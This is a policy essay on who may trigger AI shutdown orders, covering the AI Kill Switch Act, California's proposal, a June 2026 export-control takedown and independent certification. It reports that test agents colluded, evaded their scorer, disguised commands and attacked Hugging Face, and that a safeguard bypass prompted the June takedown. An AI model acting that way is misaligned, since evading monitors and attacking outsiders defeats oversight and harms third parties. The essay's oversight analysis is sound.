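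None of these studies measures false alarms directly, and all of them are about governments. The claim that developers declare emergencies too late is based on their incentives and a few incidents. The power to halt a model may also be less tempting to misuse than a government's emergency powers, because it doesn't let a minister jail journalists. The evidence gives good reason to worry about how easy it is to declare an emergency and what the holder gains by doing so, but we can't estimate from it how often a self-judged AI trigger would fail.

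### The case for letting the holder judge

Kelsen relied on the maxim that no one should judge their own cause. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth" and points out that American public law constantly breaks it. Federal agencies decide cases that they investigated and brought, under rules they wrote. Judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay. When a litigant accuses a Supreme Court justice of bias, that justice alone rules on the accusation, and nobody can review the ruling. Vermeule thinks there are often good reasons for such arrangements, and that pointing out the conflict of interest is only the start of an argument.

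Sometimes the conflict is unavoidable, because someone has to make the final decision, and whoever makes it, even a court, also decides how far their own authority extends. An independent body may not stay independent, because politicians create it and choose its members. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the head of the state's independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats.

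An impartial judge may also know less about the matter. The people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, and a simple way to find an unbiased judge is to choose someone who knows nothing about it, as courts do with jurors. The Supreme Court accepted this trade-off in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), when it let a state medical board investigate doctors and then judge them.

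Vermeule's third concern, which he calls energy, is that a disinterested official may not bother to act, while one with something to gain will. He cites Alexander Hamilton, who defended the president's power to pardon rebels even though a president might use it to pardon his own accomplices. Hamilton thought that a well-timed pardon could end a rebellion, and that the chance might pass before a legislature could meet.

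An outside judge can also gain power over the body it judges. The delegates who wrote the US constitution let members of Congress set their own pay, partly because they feared that paying the members would let the states control Congress. Similarly, a panel that could refuse to certify an emergency might trade its approval for something it wanted. Outside judges also cost money. Vermeule gives the example of a local tennis tournament, where players call their own lines in the early rounds because the organisers can't afford a referee for every match.

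Eric Posner and Vermeule had already made a similar case about emergencies in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a defence of executive power after the attacks of September 2001. They argue that the executive has the information and security expertise, and can act quickly and in secret. Courts and legislatures are slower and work mostly in public, and habits that work well in normal times, such as following precedent, are a poor guide to a new kind of threat. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies, and they don't claim that presidents are wise or unselfish. But they argue that judges are no better at spotting those mistakes, and that judges' attempts to correct them cause delay and may lead to deaths. If fear distorts the executive's judgement, it probably distorts the judges' too. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion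 restrain presidents more than legal checks do.

### What survives when the holder lacks the evidence

These arguments assume that the holder knows more than anyone who might check its judgment. A government often knows less than the AI developer it is dealing with, so some of the conclusions change.

The argument from expertise is weakened most. In the table, the government declares an emergency at an estimated probability of 5%, the impartial judge at 10% and the developer at 50%. Suppose the developer's logs would raise the estimate to 60% if they were alarming and lower it to 1% if they were reassuring. With the logs, all three judges would reach the same decision, whatever their private stakes. Without them, the estimate stays at, say, 7%, so the government always declares an emergency, the impartial judge never does, and the outcome depends entirely on who is judging. Bias therefore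 matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a ministry looking at a company's model from outside. Expertise is a reason to let the developer judge, but the developer is also the holder most likely to wait too long. The argument still gives reformers a reason to let an independent panel see the logs, because without them the panel would be as ignorant as the minister.

Secrecy is a better argument for letting a government judge its own trigger when the secrets belong to the state. If an intelligence agency learns that foreign agents have sabotaged a model, the government may have good reason to keep the source from outsiders. But much of the sensitive material in an AI incident belongs to the developer, who could show it in confidence to a small panel as easily as to a ministry.

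Speed is a good reason to trust a holder who is too willing to act over a slow outsider, but it is no reason to trust one who is too reluctant. An impartial body might always decide correctly, but so late that half the harm in a real emergency, 45 out of 90, has already happened. It would raise no false alarms, so at p = 30% its expected loss would be 30% of 45, or 13.5. The over-eager government would declare an emergency at once, with an expected loss of 7, so here its speed more than makes up for its mild bias. The reluctant developer would do nothing, with an expected loss of 27, which is worse than the slow body's.

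A government can also act only on what it knows. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and during that time even a very fast official wouldn't have known which company to give an order to. The need for speed also justifies only the first order, so it doesn't justify a later decision to keep a system switched off for another month.

Vermeule is right that somebody must have the last word, but some final judges have much less at stake than others. In the example, the threshold is 9% when g = 1, close to the impartial 10%, and zero when g = 10. His point about expense is weak here, because even his tennis tournament pays for a referee in the final, and an order to shut down a major AI system is more like a final than an early round. Politicians could still capture an independent body, or the body could demand something in return for its approval, and these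 dangers are as serious for AI as for anything else.

In energy, two biases can cancel out. An official who fears blame for a false alarm, with h = 5, has a threshold of 15%. If she also stands to gain equally from using the power, the threshold returns to 10%. Removing a government's stake in its emergency powers might therefore leave officials too reluctant to use them. The argument reverses for a developer facing an emergency in its own model, because its self-interest favors keeping the system running.

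Voters can punish a president for declaring an emergency that they can see was false. Public opinion is a weaker check when the only proof is in a company's server logs, and it doesn't work at all when someone should have raised an alarm but nobody did.

As a compromise, Vermeule suggests leaving the judgement with the interested party and adding protection elsewhere. For example, the US constitution lets each chamber of Congress judge its own members but requires a two-thirds vote to expel one. An AI statute could likewise let a minister make the first order but forbid her government to take over the halted system for its own use, which would reduce g. It could also reduce the penalties for a developer that reports its own emergency early. If that cut the developer's loss from 40 to 10, its threshold would fall from 50% to 20%.

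## How AI shutdown powers are triggered in law and in practice

At the start of December 2026, no US federal statute gave an official a dedicated power to order a running AI system to stop. According to Perez, state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but give nobody the authority to interrupt a system. The federal government had nevertheless used an export-control order in June to force two of the most capable models offline. A bill in Congress and recommendations to the California legislature would each create a dedicated shutdown power.

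### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The clauses discussed here come from the sponsor's draft of 13 July, but Anadolu Agency's report on the introduced bill described the same officials, incidents, thresholds and appeal steps.

Under the U.S. Congress draft, the secretary of homeland security may order a company to act if the secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". The secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but can proceed even if both object. All three serve the same president, so the consultation may give the secretary better information but is a weak independent check.

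Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that a developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

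None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

Only the second kind requires harm. Suppose an AI office assistant fails to send an invoice and leaves the failure out of its activity log. It has arguably concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, so the secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* described a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the draft's definition doesn't require the action to be risky.

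The main limit on the secretary is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Shutting down a model used by millions because of one missing log entry would clearly fail that test. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a graduated response that runs from slowing a system to shutting it down, but the draft only requires the secretary to consider making companies build such graduated controls. The secretary also makes the first judgement of what is proportionate, and so has wide discretion over both when to act and what to order.

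The trigger is narrow in that an incident must already have occurred, so the secretary can't act on even a well-founded forecast. If a system is about to disable a power grid, the secretary can't cite the deaths that would follow, and would have to argue that the system is already pursuing an unintended goal or hiding something. Most early orders would probably be based on those two kinds of incident, since neither requires casualties.

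The secretary also has some say over which companies the draft law covers. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at a market price the secretary determines. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary must update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule within 90 days and every year after that, but only Congress can change the definition of a covered incident.

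Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion, and thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to do only what the government's minimum standard requires instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is strong, because the secretary depends on companies for evidence. His prediction of misuse is harder to assess, since no one has held this power. The broad trigger gives some support to his worry, though a narrower definition would address much of it.

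### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted

The sponsor's draft of the bill is dated 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. The disclosure may have hurried the bill into the House, but it can hardly have inspired the text, which may be why the incident fits the bill so badly. Anadolu Agency nonetheless called the disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst, and Reason reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

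OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. As Perez recounts, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer grading them, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced system that OpenAI had not released.

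The first obstacle to applying the bill to the breach is that it excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Anadolu Agency also concluded that the incident would not necessarily have triggered the law.

The government could reasonably reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face had also not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, and that the agents were still working on the task it had set them. Both readings are plausible, and the secretary's would prevail until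 a court ruled.

If the government won that argument, it would still have to fit the intrusion into one of the four categories. The published accounts describe no deaths and no refusal to shut down. Concealment is more promising because the agents tried to evade the scorer, but a program that grades a test isn't obviously a monitoring mechanism. The secretary would probably have to rely on loss of control.

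That category depends on what counts as a goal. OpenAI wanted its agents to find and exploit weaknesses. It didn't want them to break into another company, but they may have done so as a means to the goal they had been given. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Thierer says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On his reading, the agents pursued an intended goal in a terrible way, which might not meet the definition. The government could argue that attacking Hugging Face had become a separate goal. The draft doesn't distinguish between a system's goals and its methods, although developers usually have to give an agent some freedom over its methods.

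Read literally, the revenue test also excludes the newest models, which are often the most capable, until they have been on the market for a while. It requires $500 million in revenue from the system in question in the previous year, and a model first sold this year had no revenue last year. Congress probably meant the combined revenue from a company's large AI systems, and the secretary could clarify this by rule.

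Excluding tests makes sense because developers try to provoke sabotage and concealment in the laboratory to fix the causes. If every successful provocation allowed the government to shut a model down, developers would run fewer tests or gentler ones. Congress could protect testing and still cover the Hugging Face case by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Even a perfectly worded definition would have had a limited effect in July. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it, so an order could at most have prevented a repetition. A secretary deciding in July would also have relied on a mistaken account from the company under suspicion. OpenAI first described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish reports describing hundreds of agents working together until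 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

The draft gives the secretary power to subpoena documents and testimony. But a company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, and the company is the first to judge whether an incident is covered. OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that this incident was part of a test and reported nothing.

### Appealing an order, and ending one

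A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued it to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

Suppose the secretary orders a model offline at noon on 1 March. The company must petition by noon on 3 March. If it petitions at the deadline and hears nothing, the petition counts as refused on 8 March, after the model has been off for a week. The company has until 30 April to go to court. The draft does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer before suing, so a well-advised company would probably prepare both the petition and the lawsuit on the first afternoon.

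The rule about silence is a default rule, which sets what happens when a decision-maker fails to decide. It helps the company because the secretary can't block an appeal by leaving a petition unanswered. But it also lets the secretary keep a model offline without responding to the company's arguments. If the order instead lifted after five days of silence, the secretary would have to respond to keep the model offline, but an overworked department might accidentally let a dangerous system restart.

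Under the draft, only the company that receives the order has a right of appeal. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations must be told about the order where practicable, but it has no right to petition the secretary, even though it may know much more than the developer about how the shutdown is harming patients.

After notice and a hearing, the secretary may fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, so a company that refused to comply for the seven days in the example would risk $140 million. The same official determines that an incident has occurred, orders the response, hears the first appeal and decides whether the company disobeyed. American agencies often combine such roles, as Vermeule would point out, but they don't usually do so when the first order can take a company's main product away from all its customers.

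The draft has no clause for ending an order, so an order doesn't expire, and the secretary has no duty to review it or lift it when the danger has passed. The period for petitioning the secretary has closed by the tenth day, and the period for going to court by the seventieth, so engineers may fix the fault too late for the company to use either. The company can still ask informally, and a secretary would often agree, but the secretary has no duty to answer. The secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination, the actions ordered and the name of the company, but the draft sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no special procedure for lifting the order.

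The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members took their seats. If it doesn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

### California's proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build the means to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider a kill-switch requirement (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Random Lengths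 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four outside experts who advised on it, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

The report goes further than the bill that Newsom vetoed, because it would let state officials order a shutdown themselves. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the trigger as strong evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. In the power-grid example, officials could therefore act before the grid failed, but they would have to rely on a prediction, which is harder to check than an event. A court can find out whether ten people died much more easily than it can find out whether a catastrophe would have happened if officials had left the system running.

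The proposal partly makes up for this with a second condition. The developer is responsible for containing its own system, and the state steps in only if that fails. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to act. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that it would also apply when they are unable to. The difference matters because a company that has lost control of a system may want to stop it, and a law limited to refusals would give the state no power to help.

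This second condition is easier to test than the first, because officials can ask a company to cut off an agent's access and see whether it does. As in the Prussian case, a court might well examine this specific claim more strictly than the general claim of danger. But giving the developer the first chance to act takes time, and the developer is often the party most reluctant to admit that anything is wrong.

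Faster reporting would reduce that delay. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report proposes cutting this to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. It would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. The law covers only those involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

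The intrusion probably wouldn't have led to a shutdown order in California either. Al Bayan gives a major cyberattack as an example of the danger the state has in mind, so the intrusion might have met the first condition. But nobody knew which developer to call during the attack, and OpenAI didn't refuse to act once it found out. A wider reporting duty would have helped more than the shutdown power, because the state would have received an account of the incident within two days of OpenAI's discovery.

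An order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and revise its safety guidance. These duties fill the main gap in the federal draft, although state officials would presumably still be the first to judge that the danger was over.

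Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that Anthropic had told Newsom in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Under Anthropic's plan, a judge would have to find that the danger existed before anyone had to comply, so the model would keep running in the meantime. Under the report's plan, the model stays off while the judge decides. Which plan is better depends mostly on how quickly the danger is growing. There is time for a hearing if a model might help somebody build a weapon next year, but not if an agent is already copying itself to new servers.

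After the report came out, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the attention to issues such as independent evaluation. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the recommendations are not binding until they pass one.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also weaken the plan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might then have a shutdown power but lack the reports officials would need to decide when to use it. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one.

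### Laws that require a switch

Other governments have also passed laws on stopping AI systems, but these often require only that a system be built with a way to stop it. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may use the button, when, or what counts as a safe state afterwards. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization also provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. When a law doesn't say who may stop a system, the decision usually falls to whoever runs it, so the trigger is self-judging by default.

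The outline that three members of Congress published in November 2026 would set a test of "serious and immediate danger". Like California's test, it could be met before any harm occurs. An official could therefore act sooner than under the AI Kill Switch Act, but a court would have less to check.

### The June 2026 directive

The only government order that has taken leading American models offline relied on none of these clauses. In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Claude Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June, was the same model with added programs, called classifiers, that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

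On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered that all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, be barred from access to two Anthropic models. The order led the company to withdraw both models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take one of them, Fable, down.

The department cited national-security authorities but never published the directive or explained its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier didn't provide one, since it recognised the risks of advanced AI but named nobody who could halt a deployment and expressly declined to create a licensing requirement. Without the directive's text or its legal basis, outsiders can't tell whether the department had to find that a danger existed or merely had to believe it did. The trigger was therefore self-judging in practice, whatever the law required.

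The government said that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. But it disclosed no specific finding about national security, such as who might use the method or what they could do with it. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The last of these objections is the weakest, because a power to prevent harm would be of little use if officials had to wait for the harm to occur. The others raised factual questions that engineers could have tested, perhaps within a day or two, by trying the method on Fable and the same requests on competing models, then comparing the answers. Anthropic had a strong financial interest in one result, and the government had already committed itself to the other. No outsider had a formal role in deciding which was right.

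The measure was also poorly matched to the danger because it singled out foreigners. A trick that unlocks dangerous help with cyberattacks works for American criminals as well as foreign ones. The government probably targeted foreigners because the power it had available was export controls, which are about foreigners. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would have forced officials to ask whether Anthropic could block the trick while leaving the rest of the model running.

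The episode ended more or less that way. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June and restored access on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez considers this staged return, tied to evidence that the problem was fixed, better than anything in most current laws on stopping AI. The fix suggests that the government had found a real defect, but it doesn't show that the defect justified withdrawing the model from everyone, because a company with its main product offline will fix even a small fault quickly.

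Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a process but probably wouldn't cover this case, because a way around a safeguard is a weakness that users might exploit, and none of the four kinds of incident had clearly occurred. California's trigger might have covered it if the threat was imminent, though Anthropic could have avoided a state order by acting first.

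| | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two officials | State officials, if the developer fails to contain the system | Commerce Department |
| Standard | A covered incident "has occurred" | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Unpublished |
| Review | Same secretary, then the D.C. Circuit; order stays in force | Court; order stays in force unless the court suspends it | No process published |
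| End | No clause | Officials withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed | Staged return after a technical fix |
| Status, December 2026 | In House committee | Recommendation, not law | Lifted by 1 July |

Passing the bill would leave in place the export-control power that the government used in June. A future administration could avoid the bill's defined incidents and route to court by issuing an export-control order instead, much as Argentina's president could issue emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. For the defined trigger to matter, lawmakers would have to state that officials may halt a domestic AI service only under the new statute.

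The government can also get a delay without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, under protest. The request was based on voluntary agreements that let the government examine new models early. The government can make such a request without meeting any trigger, and a company that agrees has no order to appeal. After the Anthropic order, OpenAI also had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

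The Commerce Department took two models offline in June without declaring an AI emergency. Senator Sanders declared one in a speech on 2 December, but his declaration did not stop anything.

### When nobody stops the system

The June order was unusual because someone did intervene. Perez examined some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. He had two language models from different companies classify the incidents independently, using rules fixed in advance. He found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them, or about 970. The figure should be treated with some caution, because a collection of harmful incidents will miss many cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did damage.

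Perez also asked what was missing in cases where someone could in principle have stopped the system. For economic, informational and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal authority or an institution able to use it, which a statute could provide. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. According to Al Bayan, the California report also acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable a model already running on independent servers elsewhere. It therefore recommends that developers work out with cloud providers how they would halt training, disable agents and restrict access, and that independent technical bodies test these procedures regularly.

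## Certification by an independent body

When Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed in June 2026 about how dangerous Fable was, no independent certifier could settle the question. Under independent certification, an outside body would decide whether an emergency exists, and a minister would still choose how to respond.

In a hypothetical country, a panel of nine engineers certifies whether an AI emergency exists. At nine on Monday morning, a cloud company reports to the minister and the panel at the same time that an AI agent is renting servers nobody asked it to rent. The developer must open its logs to the panel by noon, and the panel has until nine on Tuesday morning to decide whether the agent has left its operator's control. The minister may order a shutdown if the panel says yes, but not if it says no. Under a weaker version of the law, she must hear the panel's answer before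 deciding but doesn't have to follow it.

### How the WHO declares a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the weaker version. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general then convenes a committee of outside experts, picked from a standing roster, to advise him on whether the outbreak is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general makes the decision, but he must weigh the committee's advice along with the affected country's information, the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread.

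A declaration has limited legal effect. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore. The recommendations lapse after three months unless he extends them.

In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that had begun spreading well outside the African countries where it usually occurs. It met again on 21 July and could not agree, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Two days later Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first director-general to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. By then the WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories.

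The members who favoured declaring an emergency thought that the outbreak met the definition. Those against pointed out that most cases were mild and almost all were among men who have sex with men, and some feared that a declaration would stigmatise these men. That fear may have been well founded, but it concerns the effects of declaring an emergency, not whether one exists. Experts who know what will follow from their finding may let the consequences influence them, so a certifier should be asked a narrow factual question.

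It is hard to say whether Tedros was right. Cases peaked within weeks and he ended the emergency in May 2023, but vaccination and changes in behaviour had begun before he declared it. Still, a false alarm would have done fairly little harm because the recommendations were not binding, and when the harm is that small, the support of six experts out of fifteen is enough to justify a declaration. A rule that made the majority's view binding would have prevented him from making it.

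The committee had also split over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. Tedros waited that time, and declared an emergency on 30 January after the committee met again and agreed. The regulations have no default rule for a divided committee, so he could wait after one split and act after another.

### Choices in designing a certifier

A director-general who picks his own advisers could pick people who agree with him, though Tedros evidently hadn't. A certifier may also be reluctant to upset whoever funds it. One solution is a compulsory levy. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed California ballot initiative that would have charged AI companies up to 0.5 percent of their revenue in the state to fund a safety commission. No company could have cut off the commission's money by taking its business elsewhere. But the commission would have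 certified independent evaluators as well as issued emergency orders, so the holder of the emergency power would have chosen its own certifiers.

A certifier also needs a way to learn that something is wrong. The WHO's committee can't meet until the director-general convenes it. The EU's experts have more initiative, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The AI Act's scientific panel, set up on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, can issue an alert when a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The alert activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. This is close to certification, except that the experts' finding opens an investigation rather than authorising a shutdown.

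A binding finding protects the public from a minister who invents emergencies, but it also lets an overcautious panel block a necessary order. An advisory finding can't block an order, but it restrains the minister only if she faces consequences for overruling it. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had to explain overruling his advisers because the WHO publishes its committees' views. Publishing everything about an AI incident could reveal a flaw to attackers before engineers have fixed it. A panel could publish its conclusion and the vote but keep the technical evidence confidential, and the minister would still have to defend a decision to overrule it.

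If the panel misses its deadline, a default rule determines whether the shutdown order goes ahead. The better default depends on how many of the signals that reach the panel are real. In the earlier invented figures, a needless shutdown does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 90. If three in ten signals are real, blocking the order causes 27 units of harm on average (30% of 90), while letting it proceed causes 7 (70% of 10), so the order should proceed by default. If only one in twenty is real, the averages are 4.5 and 9.5, and the default should be to block the order.

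These calculations don't account for people exploiting the rule. If an order is blocked whenever the panel fails to rule in time, a developer has a reason to hand over its logs slowly. A minister has a reason to send the panel her evidence at the last minute if the order takes effect by default instead. A better statute would count a delay against whoever caused it.

### Developers that certify themselves

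AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when their models become dangerous. OpenAI's safety policy sets levels of risky capability, and the company determines when a model has reached one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

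The episode suggests that a developer will sometimes disclose that its own model has crossed a danger threshold. But OpenAI lost little by declaring this, since it could still sell Astra, and a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. A threshold with so few consequences may also protect the public less.

A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but Anthropic itself decided that this argument was good enough to
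 drop its commitment.

Outside reviewers can at least expose weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's conclusion might still be correct. METR could only advise, so the conclusion stood unless Anthropic changed it.

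### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face intrusion while its own inquiry was still going on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

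The agents had been trying to break into target programs and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents found a way to generate the flags without breaking in, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the transcripts, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

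In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. These agents did so during a developer's ordinary testing, unlike the models in the earlier tampering experiments, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. A certifier that relies on logs would need copies that the system under suspicion can't alter.

OpenAI gave the investigators good access in some respects, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. But it chose the dates they could examine and excluded its own response to the incident. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

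The investigators had too much to read, so they gave much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. TNW reported that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The extra visits helped. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a name on the message board referred to a phase of a project, when it belonged to an agent, usually one directing much of the work.

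### Embedded evaluators

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to learn how the company works before finding out what went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing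 what it covers. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is similar, but a bank inspector works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

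On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, all AI research organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

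Assessors see much less than an employee can, and they can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

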